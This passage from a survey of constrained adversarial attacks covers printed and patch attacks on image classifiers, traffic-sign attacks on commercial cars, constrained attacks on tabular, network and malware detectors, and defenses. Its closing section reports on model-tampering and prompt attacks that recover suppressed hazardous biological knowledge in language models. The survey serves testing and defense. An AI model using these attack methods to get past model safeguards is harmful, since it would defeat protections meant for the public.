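
To see the effect in the two-reading detector, suppose a and b are now features of a picture, a broad tint and a fine texture, with the same weights of 3 and 4 and the same starting score of 2. Changes to the tint always show up in the photograph, but changes to the texture show up in only one photograph out of four.

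An attacker who ignores the camera changes a and b in the direction opposite to the weights. With a Euclidean budget of 0.75, this lowers a by 0.45 and b by 0.6. The score falls by 3.75 if the change in texture survives, but by only 1.35 if it does not. The smaller drop is not enough to prevent the alarm, which sounds in three photographs out of four.

Averaged over all the photographs, the weights are 3 for a and 4 × ¼ = 1 for b. An attacker who follows this average lowers a by 0.71 and b by 0.24. The score now falls by at least 2.13, so the alarm never sounds. Because of the camera, the attacker still needs a larger change. Stopping the alarm in every photograph takes at least 0.67, whereas 0.4 would have been enough in the file.

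Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in simulation. They altered 1,000 ImageNet images to make a classifier give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested each image under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of these views. For simulated three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces, the average was 83.4%.

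They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photographs and the baseball "espresso" in 59%. It identified the turtle correctly in only 2% and the baseball in 10%. It had always recognized unaltered prints of the same objects.

We can't calculate a constraint gap from these figures, even though the goal was the same in simulation and in print. The simulated attacker also had to allow for changes of view, so 83.4% is not an unconstrained result. That figure is an average over 200 combinations of object and target label, while the researchers printed only two.

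Covering a wider range of views with this method generally requires a larger change to the object, and the attack is not guaranteed to work from views outside the chosen range. *AdvScene* reports that patch attacks still commonly use the method, but points out that a patch cannot change after the attacker has put it up, so its success depends on where the camera goes.

### Putting the real printer in the search

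Expectation over transformation relies on a guess about what the printer and camera will do to an image, but Xu and colleagues used the actual devices. At each step of PGD, they printed the current images, photographed the page and measured the classifier's loss on the photographs. They then computed the gradient as if printing and photography had left the images unchanged. An attacker can use the same approximation to defeat a detector that rounds its readings.

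The experiment used six ImageNet images, with 12 steps per attack. The classifier recognized five of the unaltered images, both as files and in print. The table shows how many it recognized after each attack.

| Budget (out of 255) | Ordinary PGD, tested on files | Ordinary PGD, printed | PGD through the printer, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
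| 8 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

This is the best-matched comparison among the image experiments here because it keeps the classifier, images, budget and goal the same. At a budget of 4, printing appeared to protect half the images, but the protection disappeared when the attacker adapted the search to the printer. The sample is so small that a single image changes the result by 17 percentage points.

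The error rate also hides part of the gap, as detection rates did in *ConAML*. At a budget of 4, ordinary PGD and PGD through the printer both made the model misclassify every image, but the loss was much higher for the digital attack. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because imperfect cropping weakened the physical search and printing limits which pixel values an attacker can produce.

In one result, the printed attack did better than the digital one. At a budget of 16, FGSM through the printer left none of the six printed images correctly classified, while ordinary FGSM left two correct when the files were classified directly. This may be because the one-step digital search was weak, or because the camera could produce images outside the digital attacker's budget.

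### Patches and road signs

Many physical attacks use a patch or poster whose pixels can change by any amount. As with the sticker on a road sign, a fair baseline is the same patch pasted into the image file.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, made this comparison for a detector that finds cars in aerial pictures. With full knowledge of the detector, they tried to lower its objectness score, which is its confidence that an object is present. In the image files, strips placed around the car worked best and reduced the score by an average of 85.51%. Outdoors, a patch on the roof worked best, which they attribute to its more consistent visibility.

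The digital and physical attacks share a detector and a goal, but the gap between them can't be given in percentage points. The paper scores the physical patches with a different measure, an objectness score ratio, which was 0.197 to 0.343 for the roof patch. The digital attack was also partly constrained, because the search penalized unprintable colors and abrupt color changes. Still, the experiment shows that relying on a digital test can lead to choosing the wrong attack. It also shows a limit to averaging over expected conditions, since adding simulated weather to the search did not necessarily help and sometimes hindered it.

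Other recent experiments give only one side of the comparison. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) misled classifiers by making traffic signs look naturally damaged. In image files, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on one dataset and 93.3% on another, averaged over eight classifiers. For the physical test, they present photographs of a printed speed-limit sign with the classifier's labels. These show that the attack can survive printing, but not how often it does. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise concludes that its patches remain effective after being printed and photographed.

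Cars on sale are harder to fool than research models, for reasons that have little to do with printing. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods for hiding stop signs and speed-limit signs, and built each attack on two surrogate models. They tested each of the six resulting attacks on five combinations of car and sign, for 30 tests in all, and ran each test three times.

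The attack failed on every attempt in 28 of the 30 tests. It succeeded on every attempt in the other two, both of which involved hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against research models that the attacks had not been built for.

Wang and colleagues traced part of the difference to memory. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been visible for only a second and then hidden for a minute. A hiding attack therefore has to work whenever the car might detect the sign.

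Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of ten moments, independently. Its average success rate is 90%, but the chance that the car misses the sign at all ten moments is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that does not exist. If that attack has a 10% chance of working at each moment, again independently, it has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten moments.

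The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% is not a constraint gap, because the cars use different models from those in the original papers, the attacker did not know those models, and success was defined differently. One of the two attacks that worked in every run had fooled other research models less than 20% of the time in its original paper.

In a separate calculation, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the attacker's goal. Some earlier attacks succeeded about 50% to 90% of the time by the usual measures. When these attacks also had to defeat the car's memory, their success rates could drop to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full access to the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar finding about whole driving systems, in which attacks that hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time could fail to change how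 the car drove.

### Records that could not exist

Many changes to a table of credit applications produce impossible records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes three kinds of rule that limit such changes. Some features, such as a date of birth, cannot change. Others accept only certain values, such as a whole number for age. Some depend on one another, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

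A valid record can still fail as an attack. Changing an applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, but it may make rejection the right decision, in which case the model has made no mistake by rejecting the applicant.

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* measured how often attacks break such rules in data on network intrusions and phishing pages. It learned the rules from the data by starting with every rule that could be written and deleting each one that some real record broke.

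For example, suppose the only features are whether a connection uses the internet protocol TCP and whether it has a TCP flag set. If the data contain connections with neither, with both, and with TCP but no flag, then the only rule that fits the data is that a connection with a TCP flag must use TCP.

Up to 82% of the adversarial examples that ordinary attacks produced broke the learned rules. A solver then changed features in these examples until each one obeyed the rules or exceeded the budget. Enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy by up to 34%. Both figures are maximums, so they do not describe a typical attack.

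Some of this gain may come from the search, because corrections made after an attack can undo it. A second attack, designed to make correction easier, still relied on the solver.

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) had the attacker check the rules each time it chose a feature to change. Attacks on network-intrusion models succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who controlled only five random features succeeded about half the time.

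The two conclusions address different questions. The 2020 experiments showed that an attacker who respects the rules from the start can still succeed. They did not measure how much the rules hinder an attacker on a given model, because they compared network models that have rules with image models that have none.

In Simonetto and colleagues' loan-model results, two constrained searches succeeded on about 10% and 97% of inputs, so the choice of search matters a lot. The "constrained" examples may also break the constraints they are meant to obey. A later paper, *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, ran four attacks on a credit-scoring model with six rules linking the features. It measured the model's accuracy and the average violation, where an example's violation is the sum of the squared amounts by which it breaks the rules.

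| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, no rules | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF, the paper's own method | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CAPGD lowered accuracy the most and broke the rules by the largest amount, so some of its success may come from impossible applications. We can't tell how many from the average violation, because a few very large violations could produce the same figure. CARDIFF came much closer to following the rules and still left accuracy lower than PGD, which ignored them, so PGD was a poor baseline if both attacks had the same budget.

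### Two opposite errors

Suppose an unconstrained attack fools a model on 80 of 100 records, but 60 of the 80 altered records could not exist. Reporting an 80% success rate overstates the danger, because it includes attacks that nobody could carry out. Discarding the 60 and reporting 20% can understate the danger, because the attacker might have found valid alterations for some of those 60 records.

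A constrained attacker could submit the 20 valid records that succeeded, so it would succeed at least 20 times. The tester has to search again among valid records to find out how many more successes are possible.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, quantify both errors on one model. It classifies network traffic from four features: two numbers, the protocol and the connection state. They attacked 1,000 records and measured how often the predicted label changed.

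| Attack and treatment | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, every result counted | 81.8% |
| HopSkipJump, discounted for unrealistic records | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, records corrected after the search | 42.9% |
| A2PM, a method designed for tabular data | 89.2% |

HopSkipJump is a black-box method developed for images. The model represents the state of a connection as a row of zeros with a single 1, but HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in that row. The 81.8% figure is therefore weak evidence of what an intruder could do.

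The discounted figure is just as misleading. Silva and colleagues calculate it by comparing the distance between the original and altered records with a threshold for realistic changes, not by counting valid successes. Here the distance was 147 and the threshold about 4, so their formula keeps only about 0.14% of the original success rate. On their scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 73 in the worst case, or "robust", when they used the image attacks and discounted the results. With attacks suited to tabular data, it scored 13, or "not robust". They warn that the higher score comes from unsuitable attacks and should not reassure anyone.

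Correcting the records after the search gave a better estimate, but it was still only half of what A2PM achieved. The correction rounded numbers and kept only one category active, which could undo the attack. With Boundary Attack, another image method, the rate fell from 68.8% to 9.4%.

HopSkipJump was not an optimal attack and the methods had no common budget, so the 81.8% does not bound the 89.2%. The 89.2% also does not measure what a real intruder could achieve. The checks covered the form of each feature but not the relations between features, and A2PM could change the protocol and connection state freely. An intruder might not be able to make those changes and still carry out the intrusion.

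### Changed features with no program behind them

A malware detector might list the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. This list is easy to compute from an app, but there is generally no formula for constructing an app from a given list. Many programs can share one list, and some lists match no working program.

Pierazzi and colleagues call the world of actual programs the problem space. They require an altered program to satisfy four conditions. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must keep its original behavior, the program must look plausible on inspection, and the change must survive any cleaning the defender does first, such as removing code that never runs.

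An attack can succeed on an app's features but fail in the actual program. In an invented example, a detector gives an app a score of 2 and raises an alarm for any score above 0. An attacker in feature space adds two features with weights of −1.2 and −1.0, which lowers the score to −0.2 and stops the alarm.

To add these features to a real app, the attacker copies working code from harmless apps. The code for one feature also calls a function with a weight of +0.5, and the code for the other requests a permission with a weight of −0.1. The score is now 2 − 1.2 + 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the detector still flags the app. The attacker could instead remove the feature that looks most suspicious, but that may be the code that steals the data.

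The two errors from tabular data are also possible here. Counting the feature-space attack as a success overstates the danger, since no app in the example has exactly those features. It would also be wrong to treat the failed app as proof of safety, which understates the danger, because adding a third piece of code with a total weight of −0.4 would lower the score to −0.2. A better search would choose pieces of code by their total effect, including the features they add.

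Some changes avoid most of these side effects. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues give the example of adding bytes only at the end of a program file. Such an attack works only if the detector takes those bytes into account.

### The comparisons side by side

Where the table gives accuracy, a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Domain | Constraint | Unconstrained result | Constrained result | Comparable? |
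|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs, 2016, fast method | Printer and phone camera | 36.3% accuracy | 36.4% accuracy | Largely: same images, budget and goal |
| Printed photographs, 2016, least-likely-class method | Printer and phone camera | 1.0% accuracy | 60.0% accuracy | Partly: the attack ignored the camera |
| Printed photographs, 2024, PGD with a budget of 4 | Printer and phone camera | 0 of 6 correct | 3 of 6 correct, or 0 of 6 when adapted to the printer | Largely, but only six images |
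| Aerial pictures of cars, 2026 | Printed patch outdoors | 85.51% reduction in objectness, strips around the car | Score ratio of 0.197 to 0.343, patch on the roof | No: different measures and placements |
| Traffic signs, commercial cars | Unknown model with a memory for signs | 51.6% success on research models, not a truly unconstrained attack | 6.67% success | No: different models and measures of success |
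| Credit scoring, 2025 | Six rules linking features | 46.6% accuracy under PGD | 39.8% accuracy under CARDIFF | Partly: the constrained examples still break the rules slightly |
| Network traffic, 2026 | Valid values for each feature | 81.8% of labels changed | 42.9% after correction, 89.2% with A2PM | Partly: same model, but no common budget |
| Software, invented example | The program must work | Score of −0.2, no alarm | Score of 0.2, alarm sounds | Same detector and goal, but not a measurement |

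## What the baseline is good for in testing and defense

Once a tester has results for both attackers, the decision about what to do with the detector depends on which attack succeeded and, if an attack failed, on whether there is also a proof that none can succeed.

| Result | What follows | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate or exact search rules out every unconstrained attack within the budget | No constrained attack with that budget and goal can succeed | Report the result with its budget |
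| A heuristic unconstrained attack fails | Nothing yet, because the attack may be weak | Try other attacks, or look for a certificate |
| An unconstrained attack succeeds, but only with impossible inputs | The model has a weakness that a real attacker may be unable to reach | Search again within the constraints |
| The constrained search then fails | Still undecided, because this search may also be weak | Improve the search, or look for a certificate that uses the constraints |
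| A constrained attack succeeds with valid inputs | An attacker with the assumed access could do the same | Fix the model or add another check |

An unconstrained attack can succeed whether the real danger is serious or nonexistent. On the two-reading detector, an unconstrained attacker succeeds with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. A real attacker with the same budget also succeeds if a physical law forces the two changes to be equal, but cannot succeed if the law forces them to sum to zero.

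A failed heuristic attack does not prove that a model is robust, though testers often treat it as proof. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* recommends using the strongest available attack for the headline result, because a weaker one had made its phishing classifier look almost immune. Hoque and colleagues state that their feature-space attacks set an upper limit on the damage from any attack with the same budget. The best possible attacks would set that limit, but they found theirs by a heuristic search, and a better search could find more damaging ones.

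A successful unconstrained attack is also better evidence of a realistic threat in some fields than in others. Phishers build their own pages, so they can set most of the features that a phishing classifier reads, and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* describes this as a reasonable basis for testing without constraints. In network traffic, the packet count limits the byte count, so many of the records that an unconstrained attack produces could never occur.

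Even a proof covers only the stated goal and budget. It gives no assurance against an attacker who corrupts the training data, for example.

### Lifting one constraint at a time

When a constrained attacker does worse than the supreme attacker, the operator will want to know which constraint is responsible, because some constraints are safer to rely on than others. For example, a physical law is safer to rely on than the secrecy of a model, since the model can leak and the law holds whatever the attacker learns.

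When the constraints are lifted one at a time, the attacker's gain at each step depends on the order in which they are lifted. At the junction, the gradient was (2, −1, 1) and each reading could change by one ampere. Suppose the attacker controls only Meters 1 and 2.

| Meters the attacker can change | Must obey Kirchhoff's law? | Largest rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | No | 3 |
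| All three | Yes | 3 |
| All three | No | 4 |

Together, the two constraints reduce the attacker's result by 4 − 1 = 3. If we remove the Kirchhoff's law constraint first, we attribute 2 of that reduction to the law and 1 to the lack of access to Meter 3. If we grant access first, the two numbers swap.

The effect of order reverses if the attacker controls Meters 1 and 3 instead. Raising both increases the loss by 3. The attacker can increase it further only by also lowering Meter 2, which requires both access to Meter 2 and the ability to violate Kirchhoff's law. Lifting either constraint alone gains nothing, so we attribute the whole gap of 1 to whichever constraint we lift last.

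The order in which constraints are lifted matters in published results too. In *ConAML*'s test with five water meters, the detector caught 2.3% of the black-box attacker's readings. Showing this attacker the detector lowers the rate to 1.2%, so keeping the detector secret seems to raise detection by 1.1 percentage points. If we show the attacker the other sensors first, the rate rises to 53.2%, and then showing it the detector lowers the rate to zero, so secrecy seems to raise detection by 53.2 points. The two estimates differ partly because the better-informed attacker searches poorly, which a tester should fix before crediting any constraint with protection.

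A procedure that avoids these problems could run as follows:

1. Fix the model, the test inputs, the budget, the goal and the score. Write down every constraint and its tolerance.
2. Attack with all the constraints in force, and check that every altered input obeys them.
3. Lift one constraint and search again, starting both from scratch and from the best attacks found so far.
4. Continue until only the budget remains. This last attacker is the supreme attacker.
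5. Repeat in other orders or, if there are few constraints, run every combination. Two constraints need four runs, and *ConAML*'s three kinds need eight.
6. Report every run with its algorithm and computing time, and add a certificate if one exists.

A tester can get a single figure for each constraint by averaging its credits over all orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Each constraint gets 1.5 when the attacker controls Meters 1 and 2, and 0.5 when the attacker controls Meters 1 and 3. But the separate runs are more useful than the average, because an average of 0.5 does not show that losing one constraint alone would have done the operator no harm.

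### Training on inputs that could not occur

Unconstrained attacks are easier to generate than realistic ones, but training a detector on them may not protect it against realistic attacks. Although the supreme attacker can produce every input that a constrained attacker can, adversarial training uses only the inputs that an attack finds, and these may be far from the ones a real attacker would send.

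Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two kinds of training on seven datasets. The possible savings are large. A realistic malware example took them 45.3 seconds to produce on average, and a PGD example took 0.002 seconds. They studied three tasks:

- Text classification: the realistic attacks replace words with synonyms. The unrealistic one changes letters, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelled examples, but only 7.3% of those from one of the synonym attacks.
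- Detecting botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers: the realistic attack, FENCE, changes traffic features while keeping them consistent with one another. The unrealistic attack is PGD, and none of its examples obeyed the traffic constraints.
- Detecting Windows malware: the realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program file and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks are PGD and two versions of MoEvA2, the evolutionary search, one with constraints and one without.

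The table shows the share of realistically altered inputs that each model classified correctly. For malware, the column for unrealistic training gives the result for PGD, the best of the three.

| Dataset | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
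| Botnet (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

On text, training on misspellings brought 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms brought. The researchers trained on one synonym attack, TextFooler, and measured these improvements against another, PWWS, so the advantage of synonyms does not come simply from training on the test attack.

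On botnet traffic, PGD training protected the model as well as realistic training with FENCE did, and it reduced performance on unaltered traffic less. For Virut, the model's score on that traffic, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, fell from 80.0 to 78.8 after PGD training and to 71.9 after FENCE training. The perfect results still call for some caution because the attacks altered only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also get 100%, and the Rbot detector scored only 63.5 on unaltered traffic to begin with.

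On malware, PGD training gained less than one percentage point and realistic training gained 19.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the attacks changed the inputs. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE pushed the inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. On Neris, the dataset they examined most closely, both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and AIMED moved the files much further than the unrealistic attacks.

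Training on examples that obeyed constraints was not enough by itself. Every example from the constrained version of MoEvA2 satisfied the researchers' rules for malware features, but training on these examples left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly lower than with no hardening. The malware result is compatible with the theory, since AIMED's files lay well beyond the distance that the unrealistic attacks covered. It remains open whether unconstrained training over a much larger distance would have worked.

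Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples did not help on text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if such examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will. Two tasks are weak evidence for "never", but a defender can still train on a small batch of easily generated unrealistic examples, test against a few realistic attacks, and switch to realistic training if the test shows no gain.

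Hardening on large unconstrained changes can also make a model less robust. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, adding examples from Square Attack at the full budget raised the XGBoost phishing classifier's average accuracy under that attack from 0.372 to 0.755, but lowered the random forest's from 0.769 to 0.720.

Training on realistic attacks also has limits. When Hoque and colleagues retrained their 14-bus detector on feasible attacks, its recall under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.53, but it still missed nearly half of the false data. They report that this worked better than ordinary adversarial training, which agrees with the malware result. But they generated some of the added examples with the same kind of evolutionary search they used for the test, so the detector may be less well protected against an attacker who searches differently.

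### The realism objection

Many security researchers doubt that anyone attacks real systems in this way. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

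Attackers also care about how much money and effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences and found only three that gave the cost of an attack or defense in money, and none that counted human effort.

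A real system also contains more than a model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The first layers block attacks that need many queries. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems.

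*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that attackers have other methods besides adversarial examples. This matters especially for the supreme attacker, who must be able to rewrite readings inside a plant and so might also be able to operate the pumps or breakers directly. Hoque and colleagues cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid, in which digital intrusions caused large outages.

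*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that most defenses against gradient attacks on network intrusion detection models have large drawbacks and achieve little, because outsiders cannot see the model's gradients and usually cannot query it, and the features constrain one another.

The evidence about today's attackers is weaker than it appears. A public database contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported. The phishing samples came from cases where the detector was unsure, so they would not have included an attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by admitting that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

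### Why a worst case can outlast a guess

Proponents of worst-case testing reply that secrecy can fail, since an employee can leak a model or an attacker can train a surrogate. Attackers can also improve, so a defense built around current attacks may not stop later ones.

An attacker can find the weaknesses that gradients reveal without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who follows much the same strategy as a gradient attack, but tries random changes and keeps the best. In Erba and colleagues' water-system experiment, an attacker with no knowledge of the model could defeat a detector by replaying old readings. Gradients help testers find such weaknesses faster, and testers have reason to fix them even if every real attacker works by trial and error.

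A defender could also study past attackers. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) infers an attacker's knowledge, capability and objective from observed attacks, then trains the model against the inferred attacker. In tests on linear and polynomial models, this achieved about 90% to 100% of the improvement from knowing the true attacker, but the defender had to know the attacker's general form in advance.

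However, a defender cannot tell from an observed attack who made it. Choi and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, one attack is consistent with many attackers. Suppose someone lowers both readings of the two-reading detector by 0.3. This is the best attack for a person who knows the weights, 3 and 4, and may change each reading by at most 0.3. It is also the best for a person with a Euclidean budget of about 0.42 and a surrogate that weights the readings equally. A defender who assumes the wrong attacker may prepare for the wrong next attack.

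The objection is right that an operator with limited money should first stop the attacks that are easy and common. A supreme attacker's success does not by itself justify an expensive defense. Hoque and colleagues show one drawback of defending against such an attacker. Randomized smoothing raised their detector's macro-F1 under the adaptive attack from 0.67 to 0.80, but it also caused false alarms in 9.1% of normal half-second windows, which would be about 650 an hour in continuous operation. As Apruzzese and colleagues argue, a defense that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common.

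The reply is right about how long a security claim lasts. A detector that is safe only because attackers do not know its parameters stops being safe when those parameters leak. A proof against the supreme attacker remains valid after a leak, as long as the operator keeps the same model and the attacker stays within the budget. If the operator can get such a proof with acceptable trade-offs, they do not have to predict who will attack.

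### Language-model testing

Evaluators of language models face a similar problem, because they cannot try every prompt that a future attacker might write. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks that change only the prompt with attacks that alter a model's weights or internal activations. In models trained to suppress hazardous biological knowledge, the success of attacks that retrained the weights predicted the success of the best prompt attacks and generally exceeded it. The model that best combined suppression with general ability scored 26% on a test of this knowledge, 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% after the best attack on its weights or activations. Tampering therefore gives a conservative estimate in practice, but the nested-set proof does not apply, because altering a model is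 a different power from choosing its input. On the original model, which had no knowledge suppressed, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends tampering tests for models whose weights anyone can download, since prompt tests give only a lower bound on the worst behavior. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that white-box access gives outside evaluators the most accurate tests but also carries the greatest security risks. Tampering tests remain rare before release, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial retraining before its release.
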